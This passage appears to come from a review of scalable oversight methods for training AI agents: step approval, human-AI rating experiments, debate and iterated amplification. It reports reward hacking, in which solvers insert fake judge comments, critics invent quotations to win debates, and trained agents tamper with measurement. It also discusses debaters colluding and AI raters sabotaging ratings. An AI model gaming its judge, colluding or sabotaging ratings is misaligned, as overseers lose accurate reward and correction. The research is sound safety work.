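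The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit from quotations. The drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). The evidence for a gain from quotations is weaker (p = 0.023), and that gain was the best of nine comparisons. If none of the nine forms of assistance had any effect, at least one would look this good about one time in five. Raters who saw verdicts over-relied on them even when offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right.

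### The help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings with the quotations and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Routing with them reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, two points better than routing to people without help. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

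A third round supports this suspicion. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the difficult sentences to these more practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations, so quotations made no statistically significant difference among equally practised raters. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy with routing to 88.9%. On the difficult sentences alone, it reduced individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

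The third round is probably the better guide to training an agent, because raters who score thousands of steps will get plenty of practice. But practice may help less with long plans than with fact-checking. People who check many facts can learn from what they find on the web, while raters of long plans may never find out which forecasts were right. Evidence may therefore stay useful to them for longer.

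### Why a usually correct answer is hard to improve on

A rater who simply accepts every AI verdict is as accurate as the AI. To do better, they have to correct its errors without overturning too many of its correct verdicts. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, $c$ the share of its wrong verdicts that the rater corrects, and $d$ the share of its right verdicts that the rater overturns. The rater's accuracy is then

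$$p(1-d) + (1-p)\,c$$

This is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

To improve on an AI that is right 75% of the time, a rater must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. The required ratio is about 7 when the AI is right 87.7% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. On the 280 difficult sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time, it was about 1.5. Routing works because it gives people the cases where they are most likely to improve on the AI.

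Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people could judge an AI system's answers when they knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after discussing each one with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the chatbot's own answer. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers reached 73%, and the other half reached 69%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but they did help on questions that the chatbot had got wrong.

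People answered correctly despite a wrong chatbot answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer during the discussion. In another 40, people had noticed it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a more capable model that made false claims without contradicting itself, whether through deception or error.

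The second study gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so this was a weak version of AI assistance.

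Ten more people did the same task using only a web search, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer and had no research questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two did very badly. This fits the idea that seeing the answer pulls people towards the AI's own accuracy, helping weak raters and holding back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

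Online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some claim in the argument and took it as support for the conclusion. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs. The bias persisted when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer.

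One likely reason this result differs from DeepMind's finding that evidence can help is that the freelancers saw a verdict before looking for evidence, while the fact-checkers who benefited from quotations never saw a verdict. The tasks and the quality of the evidence also differed, and neither team varied only the order of verdict and evidence. Still, a cautious designer would show the rater evidence about a step first and hide any AI score until the rater had given their own.

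Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On the factual questions in that experiment, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise. That strategy helps only when people know things the model does not, which becomes less common with each new model.

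### Does a person still help once the AI rater is better?

When an AI system outperformed a person, adding the person lowered performance by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (Hedges' g) in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. When the person was better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23.

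Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate the pattern. When classifying photographs of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. The analysts suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference.

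Better AI has not changed this result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 comes from 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI did separate parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

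A person can therefore still contribute, but mainly on a selected part of the work. The size of that part depends on how well the AI rater's confidence predicts whether it is right. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents audited patient records and reported their confidence, so that a clinician could review the least confident cases. Two agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to bring the whole system to 76% accuracy, the first needed human review on 39.2% of cases and the second on 29.6%. An AI rater of steps that was confidently wrong would need even more review, and its confidence would not show which steps a person should check.

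An AI rater with good average accuracy can also have a strong bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), an AI judge of literature reviews agreed moderately well with experts about whether a draft covered the right papers, but was much worse at telling good analysis from plausible errors. Experts ranked the human-written drafts first, but the judge rated their overall usefulness at 310 on a chess-style scale, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. An agent trained on that judge's scores would learn to write like a language model, whether or not its analysis was sound.

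People are most useful against such biases when their own errors are different, but showing them all the same AI output can remove that difference. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper are weak evidence, but the spread was narrower, as Demski's argument about shared errors would predict. If raters of an agent's steps converged in the same way, their average score would look more reliable but reflect less independent judgment.

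One safeguard is to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that hides the AI's assessment until the reviewer has finished their own, then shows the two side by side with the evidence for each. For step approval, disagreements between the rater and the AI might be more useful than a combined score, because they show which steps need a closer look.

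Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved: people remain the authority on what they want, however accurate AI becomes about facts, and a capable AI rater might secretly sabotage the ratings. Both arguments are plausible, but a fact-checking experiment doesn't test either. MONA's protection doesn't require a human rater. The reason to use one is that the rater must decide whether a foreseen result is wanted, and an AI may have learned to judge that wrongly.

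### Steps have no answer key

The errors in these experiments, such as false sentences and inserted bugs, are already present when the rater looks for them. The value of a step depends on what happens later, so the experiments measure detection of present errors far better than foresight. They give good reason to expect that a critic would catch the mixed-up baskets in the online shop, but little reason to expect it to warn about the old prices.

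Small differences in accuracy could matter more in long tasks. If errors were independent, a rater who judged each step with 87.7% accuracy would have a 7% chance of judging all 20 steps of a task correctly, and a rater with 91.3% accuracy would have a 16% chance. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and many would do no harm. But training favours steps that the rater overrates, so an agent could encounter the rater's errors more often than they occur in a random sample of cases.

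Human review during a task is also harder to test than review afterward. Chatrath and colleagues could estimate the effect of reviewing finished audits by replaying saved results. But if a person intervenes partway through, the rest of the task changes, so researchers have to run or simulate the rest again under each form of review.

Scoring steps is easier to study than intervening in them, because researchers can collect the scores without changing the task. They could save a few hundred steps from an agent's runs and ask separate groups of raters to predict each step's value, one group with no help and the others with a critique, quotations or an AI score. They could then continue the task many times from each step and have auditors check the results for hacks. They would use the results to grade the raters, not to reward the agent. The experiment would show whether each form of help improves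 predictions, and whether raters who correctly predict a good result also notice when the agent gets it by illegitimate means.

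## Can debate between AI systems tell a rater which step is better?

A critic can lower a rater's opinion of a flawed step, but it has no incentive to explain why a strange step is good. In a debate before a judge, one AI system gains by defending the step and another by attacking it. Recent experiments found that debate made people and some weaker AI judges more accurate. However, like the studies of critics, those experiments used questions with known answers.

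### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through self-play on a zero-sum debate game. Two agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Debaters can narrow a dispute to a point the judge can settle without checking everything else. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first debater traces through the function to defend it, the second objects to a single call to a software library, and the dispute comes down to which version of the library the live system runs. A person can look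 that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge with limited time can directly settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains NP and appears to be much larger. It includes many questions about games, such as whether a move wins if both players play their best afterward, and rating an agent's step in advance is a similar kind of question.

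The team also ran a small experiment with a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

### A debate over one step

The version of debate for single steps comes from the comments below the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. A reader suggested that models argue for and against each action, and Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, then described a similar design he had worked out himself. His design was meant for language models that reason at length, so a step is a stretch of reasoning.

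In Biddulph's design, a human rater sees a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two AI debaters each argue for one of the steps until the rater is convinced. A judge model learns to imitate the rater's choices, and the debaters train to convince the judge. An approval model learns from the judge's verdicts to score steps. MONA uses those scores to train the agent, and people keep rating steps as the AI systems improve.

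The same design could work for actions. Suppose the agent speeding up the online shop could either store a copy of every page or first measure which parts of a page are slow to build. The debater for copying argues that it would remove most of the server's work at once. The debater for measuring quotes a line of the proposed code that stores the basket page too, so one customer could see another's basket. The first debater replies that the agent could exclude baskets later. The rater reads the quoted line, sees that the objection is right and chooses measuring.

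The judge model trains on this choice and many others. Suppose it comes to give measuring an 80% chance of being the better step. Biddulph did not say how to turn verdicts into scores, but a common method assumes that the probability $P$ of preferring one step depends on the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

A probability of 80% corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 points, so the approval model learns to score measuring that much higher than copying. Training then reinforces measuring before the effect on the shop's speed is known.

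Biddulph would also tell raters to score a leap they don't understand lower than a series of smaller steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct. This works better for reasoning than for actions, because a model can usually write out the reasoning it skipped, but many actions, like AlphaGo's move 37, can't be divided into smaller ones.

### Would the agent learn only to please the judge?

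The reader who started the discussion worried that training would produce actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing. Something like this happens when a model trains against a judge without an opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small language model was trained to give answers to school mathematics problems that a judge would accept. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

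Shah replied that the danger depends on the agent. For a fairly weak agent that books restaurants online, he thought an ordinary human or AI rater would be enough, without a debate. The rater might carelessly approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked on "Book". But the rater sees what has happened so far, so they would then approve going back and be unlikely to make the same mistake again. Shah expected the agent to waste a few clicks sometimes, but not to be useless.

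Biddulph accepted that his design works only if the rater and debaters together are hard to fool. He thought this was a safe assumption for agents below superhuman level whose reasoning runs to less than a million tokens (word fragments). With a person involved, the agent at least wouldn't learn to write gibberish. Beyond that level, the rater might become so confused that their scores no longer reflected how useful the work was. Biddulph still thought an agent could win undeserved approval more easily for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step.

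Shah's reply is convincing for mistakes that show up immediately, like a wrong page. It doesn't cover the shop's stored prices, which will look correct until someone changes a price. Biddulph's raters also see the intended solution, an advantage they would lack on real tasks. A judge model that learned from them would have to generalize to tasks where nobody has such a solution.

### Arguing about things that have not happened

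Ngo raised a different difficulty in his 2020 exchange with Shah. He expected a debate about which action to take to benefit greatly if the judge could refer to the actions' later outcomes, but step approval forbids the judge from using them. Simulated outcomes were not a safe substitute in the loan task either, so the debaters have to argue about future outcomes they cannot show the judge.

Debaters can sometimes turn a forecast into a question about the present. A debater who predicts that the shop will show old prices can ask its opponent to point to the code that deletes stored pages after a price change. If no such code exists, the judge has good reason to believe the forecast. But a debater who predicts that a novel will sway its readers, or that a line of research will fail, may have nothing comparable to point to, and the judge then has to decide which forecast sounds more plausible.

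Shah suggested debate to Ngo as a way to keep the overseer more capable than the agent, since the judge and one debater can together oversee the other. This works when the overseeing debater can find the important fact and show it to the judge. But that debater may be unable to find it, even when both debaters know that something is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't feasibly work out which one is wrong, even while knowing that one of them is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it emerged in experiments with debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller claims.

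Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. In a small version, a debater claims that 8,633 is prime, although it is 89 × 97. If 8,633 isn't prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 92, so the debater splits those numbers into nine ranges, from 2–10 to 81–92, and claims that each range contains no factors. Eight of the nine claims are true, and the opponent can find the false one with a few dozen divisions.

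If the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. A quick test can still show that the number isn't prime. Both debaters therefore know that one of the claims is false, but the opponent can only guess which one to attack. With nine claims per round and three rounds, the opponent has a 1 in 729 chance of reaching the flaw.

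An agent's step can have the same structure. Suppose a debater defends a new payment system with 200 claims about its parts. The opponent may have strong evidence that systems of this design lose data, without knowing which claim is false. A judge who expects the opponent to point to a specific error will then choose the bad step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already removed the original theory's requirement that an honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes infeasible as problems grow. Under the paper's rules, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For the payment system, that would mean documenting in detail why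 every part works.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this requirement by letting the opponent, called the estimator, express doubt without locating the flaw. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until the last round, when a person judges a claim small enough to settle directly.

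If the rounds count down to 0, the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(z_k - \hat p_k)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat p_k$ is the probability the estimator previously gave to the claim under discussion. To obtain $z_k$, a program draws answers to the new subclaims from the estimator's latest probabilities and checks whether they make the claim true (1) or false (0). In the last round, the person's verdict takes its place. The prover's choice $a_k$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, and dividing by $\rho^k$ makes later rounds count more. The prover also gets a small initial reward if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability.

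In the example with prime numbers, the estimator can say, without contradicting itself, that the main claim is false and that each of the nine ranges is equally likely to contain the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't pick a range where the estimate is far off, and it gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate, meaning how many times the argument splits. An honest prover can earn an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. For any prover that answers a share $c$ of questions correctly, there is also an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

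$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can shrink with more computation. Being right more often therefore raises the most a prover can count on earning. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each argument has few subclaims, but the requirement grows roughly eightfold with every subclaim added to a round.

The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim it raises and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ probability of changing, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ probability of changing. Suppose a drug worked in two thirds of studies, and the conclusion is that it worked in most of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a $\rho$ of 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If a plan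 needs all of its 20 parts to work, $\rho$ is 20. At a depth of three, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 for the drug claim but only 1/160,000 for the plan, which would be a very weak training signal.

When an argument is unstable, the protocol still protects against false arguments, but an honest prover may lose. Using it for step approval would keep that protection but limit how well the agent could perform. The agent could fail to learn a sound plan in which every part has to work, like the rocket in Ngo's argument, because no debater could defend it reliably.

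The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. It also treats the person's final verdict as correct, which is a strong assumption if the last claim is itself a forecast, such as whether staff will remember to clear the stored pages. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and fixed an error in the original version's definition of stability.

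### Experiments with people and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with people. The experiment collected 507 judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

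*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In the debates, a stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the answer. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer and gets no response. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

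| Judge | Task | Baseline | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Technology claims | Own first answer | Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Technology claims | Own first answer | Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Technology claims | Own first answer | Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | Consultancy | Macro-F1 rose by 7 or 14 points, depending on the prompt |
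| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | Consultancy | Macro-F1 rose by 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | Consultancy | Macro-F1 rose by 16 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | Consultancy | No clear change |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | Consultancy | No clear change |

The result for people is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The judges started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of their improvement may be a return to chance. People who instead talked to a single AI adviser went from 51% to 49% accuracy. The two groups finished about nine points apart, but with roughly 100 people in each, that difference could be due to chance. The best result came from combining several people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

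Voting did not significantly help the AI judges, and discussion sometimes made their judgments worse. On panels of similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened on diverse panels. This is another reason to avoid a group of raters who share one model's blind spots.

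Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Two judges gained nothing from debate. Their critics were no better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that included some checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. With only five pairs of models, the researchers could not separate these conditions from general capability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge had to be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

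Almost all the gain came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough for a finished answer. Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. For step approval, this is better evidence that debate helps raters reject bad steps than that it helps them recognise unusual good ones.

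Earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, while Kenton and colleagues found weaker benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate might therefore be most useful to a rater who hasn't read everything the agent has, such as weeks of its earlier work.

These experiments did not test forecasts of a step's consequences. The technology claims and puzzles had fixed answers, and researchers could test the programs. The programming task comes closest to forecasting, because the judge had to predict, without running the code, whether it would pass tests. But whether code passes depends only on the code and the tests, whereas the effects of many agent steps depend on what people do later.

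### What happens when the debaters train to win?

A judge that does well on untrained debaters may do worse once the debaters train against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. One model acted as both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked them. The judge, a weaker, frozen model, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

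Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments written as if the judge had made them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. This gain over training without a critic is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak. That is more important because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

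The critic learned to hack the judge too. When its messages had no length limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. It still used capital letters and nitpicked the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations. Instructing it to be honest and confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that year, the solver became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections.

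Three of the team's less successful variants are relevant to Biddulph's design. The solver learned to hack the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it scored them one at a time, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and it eventually hacked the judge more severely. Neither variant had a critic, so Biddulph's debaters might prevent these failures, but comparisons and short steps evidently do not prevent them on their own. In preliminary runs of the third variant, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic.

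### Is the truth easier to defend?

Debaters are rewarded for convincing a judge, so training teaches them to persuade. Supporters of debate argue that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because a liar faces an opponent who is looking for the lie. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make a version of this assumption explicit. Their argument that a trained system is safe depends partly on the claim that a system good at debating is mostly honest.

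Training the agent on its steps may not require honest debaters. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. They allow it to lie because developers keep only the solver's first answer. In step approval, developers would likewise keep the agent and discard the debaters. But a judge who believes the lies would reject good steps, and the agent would learn to avoid those steps.

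Kenton and colleagues also have evidence that the truth can be hard to defend. They used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. A critic trained only to say whether solutions were correct learned to do so reasonably well, so the model could recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The team suspects the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

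Debate has one advantage over a prediction market because it rewards an opposing debater for exposing a hack. A trader who knew about the hack would profit by keeping quiet. In the loan task, the opponent could show the judge the agent's summaries of two applicants who differ only in nationality. The advantage would disappear if designers rewarded debaters for forecasts that came true, because the debaters would then learn from outcomes as traders do.

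A debate between two steps gives a debater an incentive to expose a flaw only if the other step lacks it. If both candidate summaries describe an English applicant in the same doubtful tone, pointing out the tone helps neither debater, and the agent still learns from whichever summary wins. The critic in the DeepMind experiment would gain by exposing the flaw, because it only has to show that one answer is bad. Designers who want comparisons could include a cautious option in each one, such as asking a person for guidance, so that one debater has a reason to attack any flawed step.

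Even then, debate depends on each debater trying to win. Biddulph thought the debaters and judge could be copies of the agent unless developers feared the copies would collude. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training early, before the models are inclined to collude.

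## Can breaking the judgment into smaller questions keep raters ahead of the agent?

While a debate narrows one disputed point to something a judge can check, task decomposition splits the whole judgment into smaller questions. Helpers answer these questions, and the rater combines the answers. Supporters hope that an overseer who works this way, slowly and with a lot of AI help, can stay more capable than the faster agent being trained. There is little evidence for this. In a recent test, splitting up the task helped people with long texts and searchable facts but did not help them recognise deceptive behaviour by an AI.

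### One migration, five questions

Suppose the agent that looks after the online shop wants to move customers' addresses out of the table of orders and into a table of their own. Programmers call such a change to a database's structure a migration. The rater has to decide whether this migration is a good next step but doesn't know the database. They could ask five smaller questions:

- Does the agent's task require the change?
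- Which other programs read addresses from the old table?
- Can customers still place orders while the migration runs?
- Could any addresses get lost on the way?
- If the migration fails halfway, can someone undo it?

A separate copy of an AI model answers each smaller question. The copy that gets the question about other programs splits it again by listing every program that connects to the database and having more copies search each program's code for the old table's name. One of them finds that the program that prints shipping labels reads addresses from that table. The rater concludes that parcels would stop leaving the warehouse and gives the step a low score. A revised step that updates the label program first would score well.

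The forecast follows from facts about the current code, without anyone running the migration. The rater also knows why the step would fail, which a prediction market price would not have shown.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the harder example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Each new data point about how such designs turn out would take ten years to collect. The paper splits the question of likely ridership into questions about present usage and trends, and the question of likely cost into what comparable projects cost and how this one differs. Some of these smaller questions are still forecasts, but a helper can look up evidence for each. Combining the answers also takes value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept, and at first the person makes these.

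### Building an overseer from copies of the agent

Christiano and his co-authors proposed a way to improve the helpers too, called iterated amplification. A person $H$ answers a question by putting sub-questions to several copies of the current agent $X$. They call this team $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. Training then teaches the agent to give the team's answer directly, without any help, so that in round $t$

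$$X_{t+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^{H}(X_t)$$

The person now works with copies of the improved agent, and the cycle repeats. At the start, the agent answers at random, so the team can do only what the person can do alone. Once the agent has learned the person's answers, the person can use its help to take on slightly harder questions. If the person always asks eight sub-questions, then after five more rounds a single answer from the agent stands in for a tree with 8⁵ = 32,768 questions at the bottom.

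An agent repeatedly trained to increase a measured reward eventually learns to tamper with the measurement, but training by task decomposition uses no measured reward. A good answer is whatever the person would conclude from the answers to the smaller questions.

The researchers tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One puzzle repeats a fixed shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times and asks where an item ends up. The program splits a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20 each. The agent learned nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The puzzles were designed to split perfectly, so the experiment shows that the loop can be stable but did not test whether people can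 split real judgments.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which each agent helps the user evaluate the work of the next, more capable one. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, the user would rely on helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track the characters' development. The user would train those helpers in the same way, on narrower tasks. The novel-writing agent learns by RL from a model of the user's ratings rather than by imitating anyone's answers.

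In its original form, recursive reward modelling breaks MONA's rule, because the user rates outcomes and ordinary RL passes the ratings back to earlier steps. The proposal presents this as a strength, since the user doesn't have to work out which steps deserve the credit. It also says that when users must judge the value of individual actions, the result is typically not strongly superhuman. This limit is the approval ceiling, which the proposal described seven years before *MONA*. Developers could keep the chain of helpers and have each agent help the rater judge the next agent's steps in advance, but the helpers would then have to assign the credit that RL would otherwise assign.

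### Can the overseer stay ahead?

In 2020, Ngo asked how to train an agent to superhuman level on a task like Go without valuing outcomes. Shah answered with amplification and debate. He describes an overseer made up of a person plus many AI calls, and an agent that is a single, fast model. In this setup, the agent can become far better than any person but remain less capable than the overseer, which therefore understands what the agent does. Developers still need the agent because the overseer is too slow to do the work.

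Shah pointed out that such an agent could surprise its overseer by finding a strategy that the overseer had not thought of but would have, given enough time. It could find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 if the overseer's helpers can work out why the move is good. The agent can then be at most as capable as its overseer, whose ability rises with every round. Shah conceded that developers who want an agent more capable than its overseer must rely on training to generalise well, and he saw little reason to expect myopic training to generalise better than ordinary RL.

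Ngo thought the overseer might need a significant lead over the agent, because it has to foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use. Christiano and colleagues argue that a much smaller lead is enough, and that ten copies of the agent working together still provide a useful training signal if they do 10% better than one.

But an agent also loses something when it learns from the team, and in the puzzles it was always less accurate than the team it imitated. Let $g$ be the team's advantage over a single copy and $l$ the share of the team's ability that the next agent fails to pick up. Ability grows from round to round only if

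$$(1+g)(1-l) > 1$$

With an advantage of 10% and a loss of 5%, ability grows by 4.5% a round, or about 55% over ten rounds. If the loss is 10% instead, each agent is about 1% worse than the last. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small advantage is enough only if the loss in training is also small.

### Imitating the overseer instead of pleasing it

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, argued that one version of amplification avoids Ngo's objection. In imitative amplification, the overseer works out with its helpers what it would do in the agent's place, rather than rating the agent's step, and training rewards the agent for matching that answer. In the shop example, the team would write its own next command without seeing the agent's proposal, and a program would measure how closely the two match.

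Ngo worried that predicting a manipulative plan could sway the rater, but in Hubinger's version nobody predicts where the agent's step leads. For example, the opening paragraph of a propaganda novel scores highly only if the overseer would have written much the same paragraph.

Ngo called this a reasonable point and added a note about it to his post, but he kept his conclusion because he did not expect imitation to compete with other training methods. He also asked what in myopic training would favour an agent that merely imitates. If the overseer pursues some goal, an agent could match its actions by working out what the overseer would do, or by adopting the goal and pursuing it directly.

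Demski also argued that imitating a system that plans for long-term reward leads to much the same behaviour as training for that reward, so the protection depends on how the overseer makes its own decisions. A wrong conclusion about what people value could do a lot of harm because it would affect every answer built on it.

Imitation does block the route to manipulation that Ngo described, as Hubinger argues, but an agent that imitates can't benefit from a rater's ability to recognise a good step that the rater would not have thought of. It can improve only as far as the team outperforms a single copy, so imitative amplification depends even more heavily than approval on judgments that split well into smaller questions.

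### Do real judgments split?

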